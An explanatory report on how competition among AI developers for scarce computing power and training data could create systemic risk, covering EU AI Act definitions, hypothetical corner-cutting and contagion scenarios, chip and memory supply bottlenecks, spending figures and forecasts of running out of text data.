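# Competition for computing power and data as a source of systemic risk from general-purpose AI

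## How can competition between AI developers be a source of systemic risk?

General-purpose AI models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The most familiar kind are large language models, which write text and computer code on request. The companies that train general-purpose models compete for customers, staff and investors, as well as for computing power and training data, which are both in short supply. Some researchers and policy groups argue that this competition makes harm to whole societies or economies more likely.

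ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, made a brief version of the argument in 2024, just after the EU's AI Act came into force. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, was gathering views for a Code of Practice that would spell out the law's duties. Respondents filled in a questionnaire and could attach one document of their own, under the terms in the Office's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024).

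Question 11 of the form submitted by Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital-rights group, asks where systemic risks come from. The form suggests eight answers, all of which describe a model or how a company releases it, such as how autonomously the model acts, which tools it can use, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards. The list includes computing power and data only as rough guides to what a model can do, and it doesn't cover what companies do to obtain them.

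In its attached document, ALLAI proposed six more sources of systemic risk. Five concern mistakes in building a model or the model's own behaviour. The sixth is "contextual and organizational dynamics" (section 5.3.6), for which ALLAI gives the example of competition between companies that leads to "a race for limited resources like compute power and data".

That passage is two sentences long, 49 words in total. ALLAI cites no study and describes no case there, although it cites at least one published work for each of its other five risk sources. The strength of the claim also varies. In the first sentence, systemic risks "emerge" from these dynamics, but in the second, a race merely could "exacerbate" them, which implies that some danger already exists. When ALLAI (2024) commented on the first draft of the Code that December, it asked the drafters to add the concentration and sameness of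 models as risk sources, but not the race for compute and data. The claim is best read as a suggestion that has yet to be tested.

### What the terms mean

Computing power is usually called *compute*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals to slow AI development, counts specialised chips, and the data centres and electricity that run them, as compute. A company can use compute to develop more advanced models, serve its customers or do safety research, but compute used for one of these is unavailable for the others. *Training data* are the examples a company uses to set a model's parameters, the many internal numbers that determine how the model responds.

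A *developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, it becomes a *provider* once it puts a model on the market under its own name.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) defines a *risk source* as a factor that causes or contributes to the harm in question. For example, a wet road is a source of the risk of a crash, even though many cars drive on wet roads without crashing.

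ALLAI defines neither half of "contextual and organizational dynamics", and the claim cannot be tested without definitions. Here, *contextual dynamics* are pressures on a developer from rivals, investors, suppliers, governments and other outside sources. *Organisational dynamics* are how a developer's own budgets, deadlines, incentives, lines of authority and habits shape its decisions. For example, a rival bringing its launch forward to June is a contextual pressure, while a manager's decision to cancel a month of tests in response is part of the organisational dynamics. A competitive threat has an effect only when someone inside the company acts on it, and two companies under the same threat may act differently.

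Writers disagree about whether competition between AI developers is a cause of systemic risk. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) calls the AI race "itself a systemic risk", while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats it as an amplifier of other risks. Competition by itself injures nobody, and companies could compete for years and leave the public with better and cheaper products. Anyone who calls competition a cause therefore has to name the harm and explain how competition leads to it, which is the main difficulty.

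### Two meanings of systemic risk

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" in its own way. Under Article 3(65), quoted in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the makers of products to the user. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the law's explanatory text, gives the example of a model that makes it easier to develop a chemical or biological weapon. One capable model and one group willing to misuse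 it would be enough to cause such harm, even if every company involved remained financially healthy.

Finance has used the term "systemic risk" for much longer. The EU regulation that set up a board to monitor financial stability, available on EUR-Lex, defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, recall the bank runs of the 1930s, in which the failure of local banks set off failures across the whole system. Failures spread through the connections between institutions, so a bank that made no bad loans can go under because it lent to another bank that did.

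The two definitions cover different cases. If a developer with a harmless model goes bankrupt and its lenders fail as a result, a banking regulator would call that systemic risk. It fits the AI Act's definition poorly, because the damage has little to do with what the model can do. Hacker and colleagues make a related argument that the Act, by tying systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, departs from decades of finance research on how the parts of a system interact. The objection is fair, though Recital 110 leaves a little room for such interactions, since it also mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction across a city or an entire field of activity. Both definitions describe kinds of a broader risk of harm to a whole society or economy, which is what "systemic risk" means outside finance and the Act.

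### Two routes from a race to large-scale harm

Competition for scarce computing power and data could lead to large-scale harm by leading developers to cut corners on their models, or by letting problems at one company spread to others through financial ties and shared suppliers. The same developer could be involved in both.

Competition can lead developers to cut corners on safety testing. Tarn has 10,000 chips for the first half of the year. It plans to use 7,000 to train its next model, 2,000 to serve its customers, and 1,000 to test the new model for dangerous behaviour over twelve weeks. Then a rival rents the extra capacity Tarn was counting on and announces a launch in June. Tarn can't get more chips until autumn. If it keeps to its plan, it will launch three months after the rival, and its managers expect to lose their largest customers. They move 600 chips from testing to training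 and stop the tests after five weeks.

Tarn has now reduced its *safety effort*, meaning the time, staff and compute that a developer devotes to making a model less likely to cause harm, and the speed it gives up to do so. One of the cancelled tests would have shown that the model writes working attack code against hospital software after a long enough conversation. Four thousand companies build the model into their products that summer. By the time anyone notices the flaw, criminals have used it to attack hospitals in several countries.

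The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Competition raises the probability by shortening tests, while the severity depends on the model's reach. Suppose that a serious flaw gets past twelve weeks of testing 2% of the time and past five weeks 3% of the time. Competition that cuts testing from twelve weeks to five then adds one percentage point to the probability of missing the flaw. The other two would be there even if Tarn had no competitors. Blaming competition for the whole 3% overstates its effect threefold, which is an easy mistake to make after an accident because the cancelled test is the first thing that investigators find.

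All of this could happen even if Tarn's managers aren't reckless. An attack mostly harms hospitals and patients, whereas Tarn itself bears most of the losses from a late launch. Economists call harm to people other than those who made the decision an *externality*. Externalities explain why a company might knowingly accept more danger than the public would.

Still, any of these steps might not happen. Tarn might take the chips from its current customers instead. Testing during the seven lost weeks might have found nothing. Large customers might prefer a supplier that tests thoroughly, in which case cutting the tests would lose business. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause civilisational harm, states that behaviour that is rational for each competitor need not produce the safest result for everyone, but that competition does not always reduce safety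 either. Liability, coordination between companies and the commercial value of a reliable product can all change the outcome, so anyone who relies on the effect has to show that it occurs in the setting they are discussing.

ALLAI's example depends on the link between scarcity and rivalry, which deserves particular suspicion. Two developers with unlimited chips could still race each other to market, and a shortage might even slow everyone down and leave more time for tests. But scarcity does create a direct trade-off within a company, because tests and training use the same chips. If Tarn cannot buy more, any chips it assigns to one are unavailable for the other.

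**Contagion.** Suppose instead that Tarn has a spotless safety record, runs all twelve weeks of tests, and finds that its model behaves well. To secure data-centre space before its rivals do, it signs a five-year contract at $4 billion a year, twice its current annual sales. The data centres' owner borrows heavily against that contract and rents its remaining halls to two of Tarn's rivals. Tarn's sales grow more slowly than it hoped, and in the second year it stops paying. The owner cannot repay its banks and closes halls to save money, which also interrupts the rivals' services. The 4,000 companies that built on Tarn's model all lose it on the same day.

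This is a *correlated failure*, in which many users or firms fail at once because they depend on the same model, supplier or lender. More safety tests would not have prevented it. ALLAI raises a similar idea elsewhere in its submission when it warns that providers could become "too big to fail", but it does not mention correlated failure in its sentence about the race for compute and data.

As with corner-cutting, several things have to go wrong together in this scenario. If the owner of the data centres could quickly find another tenant, or if Tarn's customers kept a second model in reserve, the damage would stop early. The race matters to the extent that it led Tarn to promise to pay more than it safely could, and led several rivals to depend on one supplier.

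The routes can also combine. A commitment made in the race for compute can later reduce safety work, because a developer that owes $4 billion a year has a strong reason to launch early. Scarce data can link the routes too. If Tarn and its rivals all train on the same few good sources, their models may share the same blind spots and fail on the same day, even though every company involved is solvent. Hacker and colleagues call this "multi-model" systemic risk, in which models built on similar data or designs fail together.

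### What the research literature records

Uuk and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to collect what academics had said about the causes of systemic risk from AI. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,452 documents from three academic databases, and the team included 86 in the review after a closer check. From these they listed 50 sources of risk and 13 categories of risk, including loss of control, damage to democracy and economic disruption.

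Three of the 50 are about competition between developers or countries:

- *Dangerous development races*, in which competitive pressure leads to neglect of safety measures.
- *Geopolitical competition for superiority*, in which rivalry between nations over AI raises global tensions.
- *Winner-take-all dynamics*, in which competition hands large economic and security advantages to a few.

No entry in the list, including these three, covers scarce compute or scarce data. The list includes data because they may be incomplete or biased, and energy because data centres consume a lot of it. Parts of the contagion route appear separately, as *dependency on providers*, *centralized platforms deployed at scale* and *algorithmic monoculture* (the dominance of a few models), but the review does not attribute them to a race. A couple of entries concern the internal workings of organisations, such as *conflicting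 objectives in design*, which may compromise safety. The list therefore supports ALLAI's general claim that scholars count competition among the causes, but does not cover its example.

Little can be concluded from that gap. The search paired artificial intelligence with phrases such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" and "societal impact", and an economist's paper on chip shortages or data contracts would probably have used none of them. Uuk and colleagues also left out newspapers, magazines and blogs, where much of the reporting on such deals appears. They describe this version as a rapid review, with fuller coding to follow.

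The three entries that do appear also prove little, because the review team only recorded which risks and sources the literature mentions and took no position on whether any of them is plausible. An entry means only that somebody made the claim in a document that passed the screening, and many of those documents had not been peer reviewed.

Later work comes close to the missing example but doesn't quite supply it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists access to the best data among the rewards for moving first, which makes data a reward of the race as well as an input to it. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) lists both overinvestment and unsafe deployment among the main risks of an AI boom driven partly by compute races, so it at least mentions the contagion and corner-cutting worries together. The nearest match is *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of environmental risks that names competition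 over the scarce resources behind AI. It argues that as those resources become more expensive, companies come under pressure to move extraction and processing to regions with weaker environmental protection. That harm results from scarcity, but it doesn't reach the public through an unsafe model or a failing company.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who assessed 24 risks in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts rated "competitive dynamics" among the five most severe risks, with a mean of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. They estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that it would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as more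 than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical countermeasures in place, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

These high numbers show that concern about AI races extends well beyond one Dutch submission. But they are averages of personal belief, as Saeri and colleagues point out, and two experts who gave the same figure may have pictured quite different disasters. The question also covered only corner-cutting, by governments as well as developers. The experts read a description of developers or "state-like actors" who rush out unsafe and error-prone systems for strategic or economic advantage. It does not mention shortages of compute or data, and it does not cover a developer like the second Tarn, which is careful with its model but reckless with its contracts.

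## Why is computing power scarce, and how do developers compete for it?

Computing power is scarce because demand for AI chips has grown faster than the companies that make them can expand. The chips pass through several factories before they reach a data centre, only a handful of companies can do the hardest steps, and a new factory takes years to build. Some of these companies have already sold much of what they will make in 2027 and 2028, so a developer that wants to train a larger model can't simply order more computing power.

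The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes AI compute as a chain of markets, with few suppliers at each stage and demand that often exceeds supply. A shortage at one stage holds up the others, because processors can't run without memory and servers can't run without electricity. The stage in shortest supply therefore limits how much compute developers can get, and that stage has changed over the past two years.

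### From chip design to electricity

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, and the next three are Google, AMD and Amazon. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to 25 October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It told investors that demand still exceeded supply and that it was working with its manufacturers to expand their capacity. Chip design wasn't limiting supply in late 2026, although a newcomer needs years to design a competitive chip.

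Most chip designers own no factories for advanced chips. They send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and its only competitors at that level are Samsung and Intel. At a ceremony in Arizona, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked that he had no more wafers to share with his customers, and a few minutes later the head of AMD joined him on stage and asked for more.

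AI companies can still get more wafers before TSMC adds capacity, however, by outbidding phone makers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic chips (the kind that do calculations) in 2025. The rest went into phones, PCs and other products.

That slack hasn't been enough. In June 2026 Wei called supply "a little bit tight" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). By October the company's managers said demand for AI chips far exceeded what they could supply (Exame, *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA*, 2026). TSMC has nearly 20 factory projects under way and expects to more than double its capacity for its newest chips in 2027 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab*, 2026). In October 2026 it confirmed one of the new plants, in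 the Taiwanese city of Tainan, which should start production in the first half of 2028. Even the world's most experienced chipmaker therefore needs well over a year to add a plant in a city where it already has factories.

TSMC also has reasons to build more slowly than its customers would like. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and must earn that back over many years, including years after a boom has ended. Before settling its plans, the company sent a team to the United States to check whether cloud companies would have buildings and power ready for the chips they were ordering, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (2026).

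The next step is packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies this step as the first major bottleneck of the AI boom, from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC controls nearly all of this packaging capacity. The four largest AI designers used over 90% of it in 2025, so they had few other buyers, such as phone makers, to outbid.

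Packaging became easier to get in 2026, but supply still hasn't caught up with demand. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) reports that TrendForce, a market-research firm, projected the gap would shrink from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end. In October, Wei said that packaging was still in short supply even though TSMC adds a lot of capacity every year.

By then memory had become the tightest bottleneck. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that data can reach the processor quickly. Only South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make it in quantity. These companies make about 90% of all DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). HBM is a form of DRAM and comes from the same factories. A wafer of HBM uses as much capacity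 as three or more wafers of ordinary memory, according to HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026), so a factory that switches to HBM makes far less memory overall.

Samsung has sold all of its 2027 output of HBM4, its latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. It expects the memory shortage to get worse that year and continue into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, as Ganglani (2026) reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. A new memory factory takes three to five years from groundbreaking to full production, and a $13 billion SK Hynix factory won't open until 2030.

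Memory makers profit when customers expect a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026) makes this point about SK Hynix's prediction. Contracts are better evidence because customers have committed money to them, but accounts of SK Hynix's contracts differ. HK01 reports that 14 technology companies have booked all of its capacity up to 2029. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. The accounts may differ because a booking can be looser than a long-term agreement. On either account, a buyer without a contract in 2027 will find much less capacity available.

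Finished chips go into data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run many of the largest and rent out computing power as a cloud service, while specialists such as CoreWeave rent out mostly AI chips. The biggest cloud and internet companies accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build. Microsoft said in October that it still could not meet demand, and that outside companies were late delivering capacity it had counted on (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

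Data centres get electricity from local utilities or their own generators. Whether they can get enough depends heavily on location, and a new grid connection or power station can take several years. *The 2030 Compute Landscape* (Heffernan) collects estimates suggesting that getting enough will become harder. The compute used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but the energy efficiency of large AI computers has improved only about 1.34-fold a year, so most of the growth has to come from using more power. Still, the evidence that electricity was the main limit in late 2026 is weak. A TSMC team visited the United States and reported favourably on its customers' data centres and power supply, though those customers had a strong incentive to appear ready.

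Government restrictions also limit access to computing power. US export controls stop companies from shipping the most advanced chips to Chinese firms, but they don't stop those firms from using such chips remotely in other countries, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Nvidia's latest sales forecast assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres. These controls would keep compute scarce for Chinese developers even if TSMC and SK Hynix had spare capacity. China restricts exports too, and TSMC has begun looking for equipment that uses fewer Chinese rare-earth metals, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

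### How buyers secure supply

A shortage of compute raises prices, but buyers also compete by committing earlier and for longer. Samsung has long-term agreements with ten large customers that cover 60–70% of its capacity, and more customers want such agreements. Makers of phones, cars and network equipment have also started to buy the way AI companies do, because they fear being left without supply.

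Suppliers like long contracts because they move risk to the buyer. Under a take-or-pay contract, a buyer pays for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. The supplier can then build a factory or data centre with less fear that demand will disappear before it opens. The buyer gets a place in the queue for capacity, but must still pay if its product fails.

Nvidia's own commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion three months later and $390 billion in October. Multi-year memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. About $203 billion falls due in the financial year that ends in early 2028. Nvidia has also told investors that it may pay suppliers in advance or give them other financial help so that they expand sooner.

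Developers make the same sort of promise to cloud companies. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has agreements worth about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. Most run for five to eight years, according to estimates by the research firm Bernstein reported in IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Some commitments are firmer than others. OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave, for example, is worth up to $22.4 billion, but CoreWeave isn't guaranteed that much. By contrast, a data-centre campus in Ohio will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases, with Nvidia backing part of the financing.

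Some companies, including Google and Amazon, try to depend less on Nvidia by designing their own chips. This can save a lot of money, since Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products. But these companies still have to compete for manufacturing capacity and parts. Google's chips, for example, need advanced wafers, packaging and memory from the same few suppliers as Nvidia's, so Google competes with Nvidia at TSMC as well as in the market for finished chips.

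Elon Musk wants to go further and build a chip factory, Terafab, with his companies Tesla and SpaceX. He hopes for a test chip in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but concedes the schedule is very uncertain. Wei is willing to discuss cooperation only if TSMC runs any resulting factory, but Musk wants Terafab to run its own. A company can also build generators beside its data centre instead of waiting for grid power. This is likely to be quicker than building a chip factory.

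### How much they are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for a large part of the money. Together they spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The *Financial Times* put the total slightly lower, at $207 billion, and found that most of it went on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Three of the four companies now plan to spend clearly more in all of 2026 than they planned in January. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate.

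| Company | Planned 2026 spending in January | Planned 2026 spending in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion | $170 billion |

The October plans add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. In July, Microsoft had planned to spend $175 billion, but it lowered the figure by $5 billion because the late deliveries kept it from spending the full amount. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend as much as $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24.

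OpenAI's planned spending has risen even faster. In February 2026, it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute. In July, Hess (2026) reported a new figure of $750 billion by 2030 in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. If the $600 billion and $856 billion figures cover the same costs, planned spending grew by 43% in five months.

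Plans are less binding than contracts, however. Bernstein added up the agreements that OpenAI had disclosed by November and arrived at $614 billion by 2030, assuming every contract runs on schedule. Late data centres or cancelled projects would reduce that total. OpenAI doesn't yet earn enough to cover its costs, and it expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to unnamed sources in Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The same report includes a forecast that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. OpenAI's ability to pay for the compute depends on roughly that much growth, and on investors who believe it will happen.

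### A contest over a fixed supply

A simple model with invented figures illustrates one possible reason companies spend so much on computing power, even though this mostly raises the price for everyone.

Suppose next year's supply of AI chips is fixed and worth V in total to the n identical firms competing for it. Each firm decides how much to spend, can't get the money back, and receives a share of the chips equal to its share of the total spending. If one firm spends x and all of them together spend S, that firm receives chips worth Vx/S, so its profit is Vx/S − x.

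A firm will raise its bid as long as an extra dollar brings in more than a dollar's worth of chips. An extra dollar brings in V(S − x)/S², so the firm stops when this equals 1. The firms are identical, which means that S = nx. Putting this into the equation gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²

for each firm, and (n − 1)V/n for all of them together.

If the supply of chips is worth $100 billion and two firms compete for it, each spends $25 billion and receives chips worth $50 billion. Together they spend 50% of the supply's value. With five firms, each spends $16 billion and receives chips worth $20 billion, and together they spend 80% of the supply's value. As the number of rivals grows, their total spending approaches the full value of the chips.

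None of this spending produces an extra chip. If all five firms had bid $1 billion, each would still have received a fifth of the supply, and made a profit of $19 billion. But if one firm bids $1 billion while the other four bid $16 billion each, it gets only a 65th, worth about $1.5 billion, and its profit falls from $4 billion to about half a billion. So a firm loses by bidding low alone, even though all five would gain if they all did.

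The model also shows why races with many firms are financially fragile. Suppose the firms have overestimated demand, and the chips turn out to be worth $75 billion instead of $100 billion. With two firms, each still makes $12.5 billion. With five, each pays $16 billion and receives chips worth $15 billion. Because all five relied on the same estimate, they all lose money at once.

In reality, supply can grow. Suppose every dollar the firms spend leads suppliers to add 50 cents' worth of chips. Five firms then spend $32 billion each, twice as much as before, because half of each dollar comes back to the group as new chips. Supply grows from $100 billion to $180 billion. Each firm receives a share worth $36 billion and still makes a profit of $4 billion. Growth in supply makes the race less wasteful, because the world gets 80% more compute, but the firms spend more and are no better off.

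The fixed version is more accurate over a year or two, because nobody can open a new memory factory in that time. Over five years, the growing version fits better. Neither version captures everything. The money firms spend goes to suppliers, who can invest it. Samsung's operating profit, for example, was almost nine times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Suppliers also don't set prices purely by auction. Nvidia absorbed higher costs in 2026 to honour prices it had already agreed with customers, and it plans to raise prices only for later orders. Long-standing customers may therefore pay less than the model implies, while newcomers face the full shortage.

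### Who goes without

Ordinary consumers were among the first to lose out as developers competed for computing power, although more expensive laptops are not a systemic risk. Engadget cites a projection that AI data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026. Samsung expects smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% this year, and HK01 reports that PC shipments fell by more than 20% in the third quarter, mainly because of higher prices.

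Scarce computing power matters more for AI safety when it affects the people who check AI models. University researchers and independent evaluators, outside groups that test models for dangerous abilities, usually rely on grants and short contracts. They can't promise a supplier five years of purchases, so they tend to rent chips at the current market price. If that price rises by half, an evaluator with $2 million for computing can run a third fewer tests, even though the models probably need more testing that year.

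Evaluators need far less compute than developers. Many test a model by sending it questions over the internet while it runs on the developer's machines. But they then need permission, and often help, from the company whose product they are examining. Tests that require changing a model, or running it thousands of times without the developer watching, are much easier on hardware the evaluator controls.

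Smaller developers can end up renting computing power from a competitor. Google, for example, rents computing power to start-ups, but it also designs chips, runs data centres and trains its own models. The OECD warns that exclusive arrangements and strategic partnerships may strengthen companies that are already ahead and affect who gets access to important inputs. It lists public computing facilities among the possible responses.

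The concentration of compute has mixed effects on risk. Fewer companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so fewer can race to build them. In the model above, firms also keep a larger margin for mistakes when there are fewer of them. But everyone else then depends on fewer companies, so one serious failure affects more people.

### Scarcity as a brake

If compute is what developers need most, a shortage should slow them down. Companies would train their largest models later than they wanted, which would give researchers and regulators more time to prepare for each new generation. On this view, the race for compute might be bad for the companies but good for everyone else, and people worried about AI should welcome delays in opening memory factories.

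Developers would almost certainly have built more powerful systems by now if chips and electricity were unlimited. Unlike most safety policies, limited factory capacity constrains careless and careful developers alike, and no company can argue its way out of it.

A shortage means that developers want more computing power than they can get, but they may still get a lot. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* finds that advanced wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023. Over the same period, the compute used to train the most advanced models continued to grow several-fold a year, and Nvidia's data-centre sales more than doubled in the year to October 2026. The shortage hasn't prevented rapid growth, though growth might have been faster without it. Nobody has a good estimate of how much faster.

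Better chips further loosen the limit that budgets place on computing power. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the same budget buys more than three times as much compute after three years. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. The trend in chip prices may not last, because Nvidia intends to pass on some of its higher costs from 2027, but a fixed budget would still buy more compute each year unless performance per dollar stopped rising.

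New supply also eases the shortage. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are building so much because the shortage has brought high prices and long contracts, which help to pay for the expansion. Several of TSMC's new plants are due to open in 2027 and 2028, so the limit may loosen for many developers at about the same time. When it does, Bernstein expects the pressure to fall on specialised compute suppliers that rely on expensive borrowing and need customers to keep renting.

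A memory shortage also slows some developers more than others. A developer with a ten-year contract is hardly affected, while a university lab may have to stop work altogether. A developer that runs short may also use less computing power for testing, as the invented company Tarn did. A shortage makes AI safer only if it slows the development of dangerous models more than the work of identifying their dangers, and a memory shortage doesn't guarantee that.

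## Which training data are scarce, and what do developers do to get them?

Any number of developers can train on the same web page, whereas a chip bought by one developer is unavailable to the others. Training data become scarce when developers have already used most of what exists, when an owner refuses access or wants payment, or when skilled people have to make the data by hand.

The data a developer needs also depend on the stage of training. In *pretraining*, which takes most of the computing power, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Later stages use smaller, more specialised datasets to teach the model to follow instructions and complete tasks.

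| Kind of data | Why it is scarce | How developers get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | The web is finite, and many sites now refuse access | Crawling, reusing and rewriting web pages |
| Licensed archives | Owners can refuse or charge | Paying for a licence, or copying without one |
| Users' conversations | Only the company that runs the service holds them | Terms of service that allow training |
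| Expert-made examples | Specialists are slow and expensive | Hiring them |
| Practice environments | Each needs a realistic task and a reliable way to score it | Building or buying them |
| Outputs of rival models | Rivals forbid copying | Sending the rival's model many questions |

### How much public text is left

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), Epoch AI's first forecast, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. Two years later, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% chance that the date would fall between 2026 and 2032. It forecast that a single model would by then train on the entire usable stock.

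The date moved because other researchers had discovered two things. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than collections of books and papers, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. Models could also be trained on the same text several times and keep improving, which multiplied its value by another two to five.

Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate of the stock on Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. They estimated that an average page holds 7,000 bytes of plain text and that a token is about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens. They judged that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on. If a fifth is good enough and training on it repeatedly triples its value, the result is 306 trillion tokens, close to their published estimate of 300 trillion.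 Their 90% confidence interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

A short calculation shows how soon demand could catch up. Suppose the largest dataset has 15 trillion tokens, as that of Meta's Llama 3 did in 2024, and grows 2.5 times a year. After t years it has 15 × 2.5^t trillion tokens, and it matches the stock when

15 × 2.5^t = 300, so t = ln 20 / ln 2.5 ≈ 3.3 years.

That would be some time in 2027. It would take 2.1 years with a stock of only 100 trillion tokens and 4.6 years with 1,000 trillion, so a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by two and a half years. The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI also gives a rate of 3.7 times a year for language datasets, which would shorten the time from 3.3 years to 2.3. Growth of 1.5 times a year would lengthen it to 7.4.

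Developers can also use up text faster by choosing to train small models on a lot of it. Such a model is cheaper to run than a large model trained on less text, so a company with many customers may prefer it. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining. They calculated that overtraining by a factor of five would bring forward the date when text runs out to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025.

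### How the forecast stands in 2026

Demand has grown more slowly than the forecast assumed, at least among developers that publish their figures. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. If datasets had grown 2.5 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 94 trillion by 2026. Actual growth was about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate a dataset wouldn't reach 300 trillion tokens until 2031 or 2032.

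Two models from two companies can't establish a trend, though. OpenAI and Google never published the dataset sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and their newest models may use far more text than DeepSeek's. The forecast's range also runs to 2032, so it could still prove correct.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining partly to a lack of chips and partly to more efficient ways of turning compute into better performance. If that is right, the lack of chips has delayed the point at which developers run short of text.

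Developers also need less human text because they now generate so much *synthetic data*, meaning text written by AI models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a collection of 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion are synthetic. The American developer Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), its supplier DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the collection, mostly by rewriting web pages.

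If half of every dataset were synthetic, demand for human text would halve. In the calculation above, that delays the shortage by only nine months because demand grows so quickly. If synthetic text provided all future growth, demand for human text would never catch up with the stock. But a page rewritten by a model contains no new facts except any the model adds, and those may be wrong.

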